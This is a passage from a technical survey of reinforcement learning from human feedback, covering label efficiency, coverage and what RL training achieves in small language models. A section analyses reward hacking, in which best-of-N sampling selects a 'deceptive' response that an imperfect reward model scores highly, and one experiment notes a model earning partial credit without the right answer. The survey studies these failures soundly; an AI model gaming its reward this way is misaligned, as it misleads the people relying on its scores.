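The same paper projects that one million labels would match the standard method with one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. The researchers extrapolated this figure by fitting a two-parameter curve to each method's win rates and extending both curves. They had 200,000 training prompts, each with one comparison, so the standard method's curve extends to 5,000 times the largest amount of data used to fit it. A small error in the fitted exponent would greatly change the projected gain.

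In this experiment, the new method needed fewer labels than the standard method without drawing more samples in total. The new method draws 16 responses to choose each comparison and another 16 to update the policy, or about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The standard method draws two for each comparison and two for each update, or about 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels.

Poor coverage would still be a problem for such a method. If the policy gives a good response a probability of 0.1%, a pool of 16 responses contains it only 1.6% of the time, and the learner can select only from the pool.

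Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, also save labels by choosing which prompts to request them for. Their learner draws 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best. The learner requests a label if the votes are split, and the ensemble labels a pair itself if they mostly agree. The learner uses these synthetic labels to train the policy but not the reward models, which could otherwise reinforce their own errors.

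AERO achieved higher win rates than three other methods with the same number of labels, in tests on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its lead over the best of the three, which also explores actively, was fairly small for the Llama model.

AERO also discards pairs whose outcome the ensemble predicts to be close to a coin flip, treating them as inherently ambiguous. This may avoid noisy training data. But under the Bradley-Terry model, close comparisons give the most information about the size of a reward gap, and at small β even a small gap has a large effect on the optimal policy.

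The table summarizes what each piece of work establishes about labels and how it treats sampling.

| Work | Result about labels | Main assumption | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yan | Regret polynomial in all parameters | Bradley-Terry choices from a finite list of responses, no prompts | Cost not bounded |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Regret logarithmic in T, with a factor exp(1/β) | True preference model is among the candidates | Two responses per round, cost of drawing them not bounded |
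| Asghari and colleagues | Under 20,000 labels match 200,000 | Simulated Bradley-Terry raters | About 32 responses per label |
| Singhal and colleagues | Higher win rates for the same number of labels | A reward model acts as the rater | At least 20 responses per label |

The bandit description is enough to work out how informative a comparison is and which available responses to compare, but we also need the sampling count to tell how hard it is to generate a good response.

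### More samples against an imperfect reward model

All of these results assume that the source of feedback defines the goal. If its ratings are wrong by at most b for every response, a policy within ε of the optimum for the ratings is within ε + 2b of the optimum for the true reward. But a learned reward model may be badly wrong on a few rare responses, and a search for high scores is likely to find them.

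*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for a single prompt. The learner draws N responses from the base model and receives each one's probability and its score from a fixed reward model. It has no access to the true reward and cannot get new labels, so N is the only quantity counted. The reward model's error, ε_RM, is the square root of the average squared difference between its score and the true reward, over responses from the base model.

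The simplest algorithm in this framework is best-of-N, which returns the response with the highest score. Suppose the base model produces three kinds of response:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deceptive | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong about one response in a thousand, so ε_RM² is 0.001. Best-of-N returns a good response only if it draws at least one good response and no deceptive one.

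| N | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00004 |

The score keeps rising with N, but the true reward peaks at about N = 44 and then falls to almost nothing. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same two effects occur in general. They measure coverage by an average, C, instead of a maximum. C is the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from the policy π* that the learner hopes to match. Once N is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall of best-of-N from π* is at most about

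R_max · C/N + √N · ε_RM

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the risk of missing the good responses, which falls as N grows.

The second term comes from the reward model's errors. A response can be returned only if it is among the N draws, so best-of-N can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on the returned response is therefore at most √N · ε_RM. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the shortfall grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

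Even with the best choice of N, the error can be on the order of ε_RM^(2/3), whereas the best possible algorithm achieves √C · ε_RM. With ε_RM = 0.001 and a moderate C, the first error is about 0.01 and the second is closer to 0.001.

No algorithm can remove the error completely. For every algorithm in the framework, there are problems in which the shortfall is at least

¼ · √C · ε_RM

however many samples it draws. With C = 1,000 and ε_RM² = 0.001, this is 0.25. Poor coverage therefore does harm in two ways. The learner needs more samples to find good responses, and the reward model is less reliable on them because the base model rarely produces them.

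T_comp measures only the first kind of harm. It counts the draws a learner needs to find responses that the source of feedback rates highly, whether or not those ratings are right. SpannerSampling has some protection because it can submit a deceptive response for rating and receive its true reward of 0. But if a learned reward model supplies the ratings, it will give the deceptive response the same wrong rating again.

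In the label-saving experiments, Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to provide labels and to judge the final policy, so an error in the simulator would not show up in their win rates. Singhal and colleagues also measured win rates with the reward model that supplied their labels, but they added a test with an outside judge.

### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how much it trusts high scores. It gives each response the probability

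π_ref(y|x) · max{0, (score − λ)/β}

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the best policy when the penalty for leaving the base model is the χ²-divergence, which grows with the average squared ratio between the two policies' probabilities, instead of the KL divergence.

The learner estimates λ from a set of samples and then uses rejection sampling. In the example above, the theory suggests a β of about ε_RM/√C, or 0.01, which gives λ = 0.802. A good response becomes 9.8 times as likely as under the base model, which raises its probability to 98%, and a deceptive one becomes 19.8 times as likely, which raises its probability to 2%. The average true reward is 0.88. Drawing more samples makes the algorithm follow this policy more exactly but does not raise the probability of a deceptive response above 2%.

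The KL penalty gives less protection because its weights grow exponentially with the score. At β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy would also be fairly safe here, giving a deceptive response 2.6% of the time. At β = 0.01, it would give one 99.5% of the time. The two penalties use β on different scales, so the same β does not give the same protection under both. But Huang and colleagues cite a proof that on some problems the KL penalty cannot match the χ² guarantee at any β. The theory of exploration also mostly studies small β, where an error in the reward model does the most damage.

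With the right β, the new algorithm's shortfall is at most about √C · ε_RM, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. It needs on the order of R_max · √C/ε_RM samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. But setting β requires both C and ε_RM, which are usually unknown.

The experiments confirm that best-of-N can get worse with more samples, but the advantage of the new algorithm is less clear. Huang and colleagues tested several models on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, using four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. For Phi-3-Mini, the table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). Best-of-N used N = 8,192.

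| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 3.4 ± 3.8 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 18.4 ± 4.0 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 41.5 ± 4.3 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 21.7 ± 4.2 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |

With the smallest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 responses to school mathematics problems was worse than taking a single random one, and pessimism avoided this loss. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, and the choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. The comparison favors pessimism somewhat, because the researchers chose the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N.

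They suggest that the gap is small because these answers are either right or wrong. If the target policy is equally likely to pick any correct answer, average and worst-case coverage are equal, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal under their theory. They expect a larger difference when the score also depends on the quality of the reasoning, but did not test this.

### Preferences that no single reward can represent

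Sometimes no true reward exists for a model to get wrong. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank responses A, B and C as follows:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second group prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third group prefers C to A and A to B.

Each group's preferences are consistent, but two-thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a single reward would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If the learner collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts even odds for every pair.

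A general preference model avoids this by assigning a win probability to every pair of responses. It requires only that the two responses' win probabilities add up to one. Since there may be no best response, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* defines the goal through a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and its score is the probability that its response is preferred, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. The target is the game's equilibrium, where neither policy can improve its score by changing. If the base model chooses A, B and C equally often, so does the equilibrium policy. A policy that always gave A would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always gave C.

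The paper's logarithmic regret bound applies to this setting, but the learner has to compute the equilibrium of its estimated game in every round. For text, this again means searching an enormous number of responses. Foster and colleagues' guarantees do not apply, because they rely on reward differences that are linear in the features. But the coverage coefficient still makes sense. The equilibrium policy raises no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), the same cap as for rewards between 0 and 1.

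General preference models still do not represent disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the brief answer a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the base model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives the detailed answer only 0.03% of the time. The equilibrium of the general preference model at the same β gives the detailed answer 12% of the time, because the two answers' win probabilities differ by less than their rewards.

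Both models would produce the same policies if every rater were undecided and chose the brief answer 60% of the time. To distinguish the two situations, the learner would need data showing which labels came from the same person. It could then learn to give each person the kind of answer they prefer.

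## Whether coverage predicts what training achieves in real models

The theory so far takes the base model's coverage as given. A real model gets its coverage from earlier training, and forecasting the results of reinforcement learning (RL) requires measuring it first. Experiments on small open models suggest that RL rarely teaches a response the base model almost never produces. They also show that coverage can improve during training, so its starting value is an imperfect predictor of the results.

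### Where a base model's coverage comes from

A base model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If good responses occur in that text, the model should give them some probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how much, using a measure they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a random prompt, y is a response drawn from a target distribution π, and π̂ is the trained model. Cov_N is the share of responses drawn from π that are at least N times less likely under π̂ than under π.

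The coverage coefficient C_cov depends only on the largest ratio. Suppose a model makes good responses 20 times too rare on 99% of prompts and a billion times too rare on the rest. C_cov is then a billion, but Cov_100 is only 1%. The coverage profile is more useful for predicting average performance, because a learner that fails on 1% of prompts can still do well on the others.

Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling, with on the order of N draws, falls short of a target policy by about Cov_N. They say the link to RL methods such as GRPO is less well understood.

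### Why a lower loss can mean worse coverage

Developers usually track pre-training by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual text. Apart from a constant, this equals the KL divergence of the model from the data, which is the average of log(π/π̂). The loss therefore depends on the average log-ratio, while best-of-N depends on how often the ratio is very large. In the following example, the data contain only good responses.

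| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses on 90% of prompts | 20 times too rare | As common as in the data |
| Good responses on the other 10% | 20 times too rare | About 500 million times too rare |
| KL divergence from the data | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Success in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Success within 100 attempts | 99.4% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and the better first answers, but model A is the better starting point for a learner that can make 100 attempts per prompt.

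Long responses make the loss even less informative, because the divergence adds up over tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e). A 1,000-token response with a divergence of 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 10. The bound then guarantees a failure rate of 10% only after about exp(100) attempts, which is far more than real models need.

Their main theorem helps explain why. For a model with d adjustable weights on fixed features, trained on n examples, Cov_N is at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The response length H appears in this bound only inside a logarithm. The KL divergence, by contrast, can be as large as H/(4n) even with a single weight.

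The proof uses the fact that training picks the model that gives the data the highest total log-probability. If a model gives an example 1/N of its true probability, that example lowers the model's total by log N relative to the true distribution's. A model that does this on many examples can't have the highest total, whatever probabilities it gives the rest.

The guarantee does not ensure coverage of rare responses, which is where RL most needs it. Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the data and the model is trained on 500 examples. The response has a 61% chance of never appearing, in which case the best-fitting model may give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, while Cov_N is only 0.1% for every N. Such a model covers the data well but has no coverage of a later task that requires exactly that response.

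In general, good responses must be reasonably common in the data. If they make up 10% of the data and Cov_10 is 1%, best-of-100 can fail about 10% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent can bring back the dependence on length, but normalizing the gradients removes it.

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by training small models on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than the KL divergence did. They could calculate the profile because they knew the data distribution. The distribution of web text is unknown, so experiments on real models measure success rates instead.

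### Raising and lowering coverage before training

The most direct test is to change a model's coverage and then apply the same RL procedure. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using a film line that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". The reward was positive only if the model produced the whole line. Before RL, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the line more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unchanged. They estimated each probability of producing the line from 10,000 samples.

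| Model | Raised: before RL | Raised: after RL | Unchanged: before RL | Unchanged: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

The copies that had learned to avoid the line never produced it, before or after RL. Model size did not make up for missing coverage, since the unchanged 8-billion-parameter model also stayed at zero.

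These results depend on how long training lasts. The unchanged Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then improved rapidly. Qwen3-1.7B rose twentyfold, to 10%, and might have risen further in a longer run.

Similar starting success rates did not always lead to similar results after training. On one competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a success rate of 3.92%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting rate on the film line. Training with a reward for the right answer alone raised it to only 10.2%.

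### Forecasting from the share of problems solved

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested whether measurements of a base model can predict what RL will achieve. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns 82134 into 12134. The test problems require two to four operations, including both F and G.

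Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, producing 18 starting points, and then applied the same RL procedure to each. The reward required every step to be correct. The table shows five of the starting points for Qwen3-1.7B, measured on 150 new problems with 64 attempts per problem.

| Supervised training | Success per attempt before RL | Problems solved at least once before RL | Success per attempt after RL |
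|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% |

The second row is the most informative. The model could perform each operation perfectly when tested separately, but it never combined them correctly, so RL had no correct combinations to reinforce. A hundred examples of combined operations were enough to change this.

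Across all three models, RL improved every starting point that had solved at least one test problem. Of the nine that had solved none, eight stayed at zero. The exception, Gemma-3-1B after separate training on F and G, rose from 0% to 47.6%.

The share of problems solved at least once predicted performance after RL better than the average success rate did. Before RL, one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded in 4.6% of attempts and solved 7.3% of the problems at least once. Another succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but solved 9.3% of the problems at least once. After RL, the second version reached 39.9%, compared with 31.1% for the first.

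Qu had also proposed measuring how well a model performs each operation separately, but acknowledges that the experiment does not show this improves the forecast. Models that had seen G only in combinations could use it there but nearly always failed when asked to perform it alone.

### What policy gradients can achieve from a given start

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, give a mathematical account of why the start matters. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, adjust the model's weights to make rewarded responses more probable. In their setting, each prompt has one correct response of H tokens, which earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. The basic update is

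new weights = old weights + step size · reward · gradient of log π(y|x)

A wrong response has a reward of 0 and changes nothing, so training amounts to supervised learning on the correct responses that the learner draws.

The model scores each next token by a weighted sum of fixed features. The main assumption is a margin γ, which means that some weight vector of length 1 gives the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other, provided that the response has been correct so far. Supervised training then reaches an average error of ε after about 1/(γ²ε) examples, apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner draws the correct response with probability α, only a fraction α of its draws provide an example, so it needs about

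1/(αγ²ε)

draws. With α = 1%, ε = 5% and γ = 0.1, this is 200,000. The theorem covers whichever prompts have a probability of at least α, with an extra factor of one divided by their share of all prompts.

The learner can use fewer reward queries by trying its current policy first and searching with the base model only when the policy's answer is wrong. It makes only about 1/γ² mistakes during training, so it needs the long search about that many times. The total falls to about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, or 12,000 in the example.

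The probability α of the correct response varies across prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu summarize this variation with the likelihood quantile Q(ε), the largest value q such that at most a share ε of prompts have α ≤ q. The learner can ignore the prompts with the lowest α, up to a share of about ε, and Q(ε) is the value of α on the hardest remaining prompt. Q(ε) contains the same information as the coverage profile of a target that always answers correctly.

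Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of 20% on nine-tenths of prompts, 0.1% on another 8%, and 10⁻³⁰ on the last 2%. With γ = 0.1, the theory gives these approximate costs:

| Target error ε | Likelihood quantile Q(ε) | Reward queries |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 10⁻³⁰ | 10³² |

The last row shows what they call the base model barrier. Guessing uniformly among b possible tokens at each of H positions finds the correct response with probability b^(−H), which is about 10⁻³⁰ for two tokens and 100 positions. On prompts where the base model does no better than this, the learner needs exponentially many reward queries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

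Better pre-training does not always help. For some problems, any method that learns from fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples leaves Q(ε) at the level of uniform guessing. With many more examples, ordinary supervised training already achieves an error of ε. In this worst case, RL adds almost nothing. The Qwen models above were more favorable starting points because their success rates left room for improvement but were high enough for RL to use.

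The barrier concerns reward queries, but SpannerSampling needs few of them even when coverage is poor, because the two results make different assumptions. SpannerSampling assumes that rewards are linear in known features, so a few queries are enough to predict many other rewards. In the barrier's setting, finding that a response is incorrect gives almost no information about which response is correct.

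### Rewarding each step

With a process reward, the learner can check whether a partial response is correct so far. If it also has prefix access, it can find the correct response one token at a time, similar to how it finds the hidden path, instead of guessing the whole response at once.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the total number of reward queries is then about

H · min{1/Q_token(ε), b}/γ² + 1/(γ²ε)

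Q_token is the likelihood quantile for the least likely token of the correct response, rather than for the whole response. The work required grows in proportion to the response's length, and even a useless base model multiplies it by at most b.

An experiment tested this on an artificial task with 128 positions and 32 possible tokens. The base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² on four of the 32 types of prompt. Training with rewards for complete responses never improved performance on these four, but training with process rewards did. The theorem assumes a perfect check of every prefix, which provides far more information than the known final answer to a mathematics problem.

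Clay and colleagues tried a less exact form of partial credit. For the film line, the reward depended on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target. For the mathematics problem, a 32-billion-parameter model judged which of five solution steps the response had completed.

| Task and model | Before RL | After RL, reward for full success only | After RL, partial credit |
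|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Mathematics, same model trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that partial credit can teach behavior with almost no support in the base model. But it improved only starting points with a measurable success rate, and none of those measured at 0.00%. In the last row, the model's average reward did climb to about 0.6, the reward for completing all five steps without the right final answer. The mathematics test also involved only one problem, so a high score does not show that the model could solve similar ones.

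### Three claims about what RL can do

Discussions of coverage often run together three different claims:

- Low coverage makes search expensive. This is the claim that Foster and colleagues proved, for the worst case and for learners that use the sampling oracle.
- RL only sharpens the base model, meaning that it makes answers the model could already find more reliable. This is a claim about what particular training runs do, and experiments can test it.
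- RL cannot create new ability. This would have to hold for every training method and every amount of computation, and neither the theorem nor the experiments establish it.

The main evidence for sharpening comes from Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. According to Qu's summary, models trained with RL did much better than the base models when k was small, but the base models often caught up when k was large.

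For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the same improvement without training, by sampling from a sharpened base model. Sharpening a distribution makes its likely responses even more likely, for example by squaring every probability and rescaling. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report that this method matched or outperformed RL. This shows that the base model already contained much of what RL appeared to add on those tasks. It does not show that RL found its answers in the same way, or that sharpening would work equally well on other tasks.

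Pass@k cannot establish whether an ability is entirely new. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible response some probability, so the base model would eventually solve every problem with unlimited attempts. It may also guess short or multiple-choice answers correctly. Experiments can, however, show whether RL lets the model find a solution within a realistic number of attempts when the base model could not.

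### Evidence that RL extends what a model can do

Some of the strongest evidence comes from tasks with many steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after RL on four tasks that require repeated interaction, including programming and database queries. The trained models continued to outperform the original models as the number of attempts grew.

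The trained model's individual steps were no better than the base model's. Given the same situation, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in a navigation game. Its advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong step, the trained model chose the better next step about two-thirds of the time in both tasks. It went on to succeed in 38.5% of these programming cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model. When few turns were allowed, the trained model had little time to recover from mistakes, and its lead shrank or reversed.

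This fits the difference between token-level and whole-response coverage. The trained model's actions were nearly as plausible under the base model as the base model's own, but many plausible actions in a row can form a very unlikely sequence. On the trained model's successful runs, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities averaged about 228. This figure overstates how rare success is for the base model, because each ratio is for one exact text, including its reasoning, and the base model may succeed with many other texts.

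An experiment with search questions gives weaker support. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and allowed 64 attempts at each test question. In the hardest category, the second search depends on what the first one finds.

| Test, 100 questions each | Base model | After supervised training | After RL |
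|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On dependent searches, RL gained five questions and lost one. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, it gained three and lost three, so a few changes in either direction are normal. If each changed question were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The difference between RL and supervised training is clearer. RL solved nine dependent-search questions that the supervised model did not, while the supervised model solved only one that RL did not. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

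Controlled studies suggest when to expect each result. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, a 2025 study of skill combination, the model trained with RL stayed ahead of the model without RL up to 512 attempts if it had already learned the separate skills. If supervised training had covered the combined task, the model without RL caught up within 32 attempts. In Qu's results, mastering the separate skills was not enough when the model never combined them successfully during training.

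The evidence therefore suggests that RL sometimes does more than sharpen, although sharpening seems common when the base model can already produce complete solutions. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and short training runs, so they do not set a limit for frontier systems, which may have far better coverage and much more compute for finding rare solutions.

### How practice on one prompt changes answers to others

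In a real network, an update on one prompt changes the answers to others, so training on easier prompts can improve coverage on harder ones. The weak oracle leaves this out. It always draws from the same base model, so a rare response to a hard prompt stays equally rare however many easier prompts the learner has mastered. The strong oracle allows for some of this effect, because the same weights θ apply to every prompt, but the lower bound uses a problem with only one prompt, so there is no easier one to practice on.

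Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 10% of the time. It solves a two-step problem once in 100 attempts and a four-step problem once in 10,000. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve four-step problems 66% of the time. The learner never has to make the 10,000 attempts expected from the model's original coverage.

Gemma's unexpected improvement in Qu's experiment shows this kind of transfer. The model had solved none of the 150 test problems but had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Qu found these rare successes only after looking through the training logs. A forecast based only on the test problems would not have included them.

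Two other studies held back particular combinations on purpose:

- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training data excluded every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with the longer forms built from it. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to use these forms. The base model could write them, but it very rarely applied them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget.
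- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) tests models on chains of four operations. RL on chains of three raised accuracy by 37.8 percentage points, to 42.6%. RL on single operations, from the same starting model, raised it by only 10 points.

Transfer can also do harm. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards, which carry no information about quality. With 100 mathematics prompts, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions declined only slightly. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three collapsed. But random rewards on a few mathematics prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, probably because they reinforced answers that were already likely and often correct. A rise in test scores after RL therefore does not prove that the model learned anything from the rewards.

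### Changing what the model sees

A language model normally chooses its next step based on everything it has written so far. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) argues that this makes learning needlessly hard. In many tasks, a short description of the current situation, called a Markov state, contains everything that matters for the next decision. A chess player, for example, mostly needs to see the board and can ignore the earlier moves.

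They illustrate the point with a combination lock that has ten states and two actions. The right action moves the learner forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Ten moves can produce 1,024 histories but only ten states. A small network given the state learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while one given only its past actions had not learned it after 800,000.

Yuan and Xie then trained Qwen3-4B on Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki puzzles. Sokoban players push boxes to marked squares, and Futoshiki players fill a grid with numbers that must satisfy inequalities. The researchers gave the models a short supervised warm-up before RL and tested them with 128 attempts per puzzle. During testing, a second model predicted how each move would change the board.

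On Sudoku, every version had solved at least 96% of the puzzles at least once before RL, and afterwards succeeded in 91% to 97% of attempts. The differences were much larger on the other two puzzles:

| Puzzle | What the model sees | Solved at least once before RL | Solved at least once after RL | Success per attempt after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Past moves | 22% | 4% | 2.3% |
| Sokoban | Current board | 28% | 81% | 76.1% |
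| Sokoban | All boards and moves | 61% | 67% | 57.4% |
| Futoshiki | Past moves | 5% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Futoshiki | Current board | 11% | 85% | 75.0% |
| Futoshiki | All boards and moves | 20% | 55% | 44.4% |

Initial coverage predicted the final result poorly here. On both puzzles in the table, the model that saw all boards and moves started with the best coverage but finished behind the one that saw only the current board. A model that sees less irrelevant information can more easily apply what it learned from one sequence of moves to another that leads to the same position.

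Yuan and Xie make a similar comparison in their theory. When the model sees the history, their bound on the shortfall depends on how well the learner's policy covers the optimal policy's histories, whose number can grow exponentially with length. When the model sees the state, the bound depends on coverage of states, plus 2H³ times the error rate of the predictor that supplies those states. For H = 30, this term is below 0.1 only if the predictor makes fewer than about two errors per million steps.

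They present Markov states as a way around the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, which they read as a general obstacle to discovery. But Foster and colleagues proved only that some problems with poor coverage are hard. In the problem used for the proof, responses share no states that would let the learner apply what it finds in one response to another. The puzzles have much more structure, so success on them does not contradict the theorem.

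The comparison also put the models that saw only their past moves at a disadvantage, because Yuan and Xie did not let any model reason in writing before it moved. They ruled this out because the base model would often have worked out future boards for itself. A model that can reason in writing may already gain much of the benefit of being shown the board. Yuan and Xie suggest using the current code and its error messages as the state in programming, and the results established so far as the state in mathematics. Their experiments cover only puzzles, where the board describes the situation completely. A list of proved lemmas may leave out useful information, such as which approaches have already failed.
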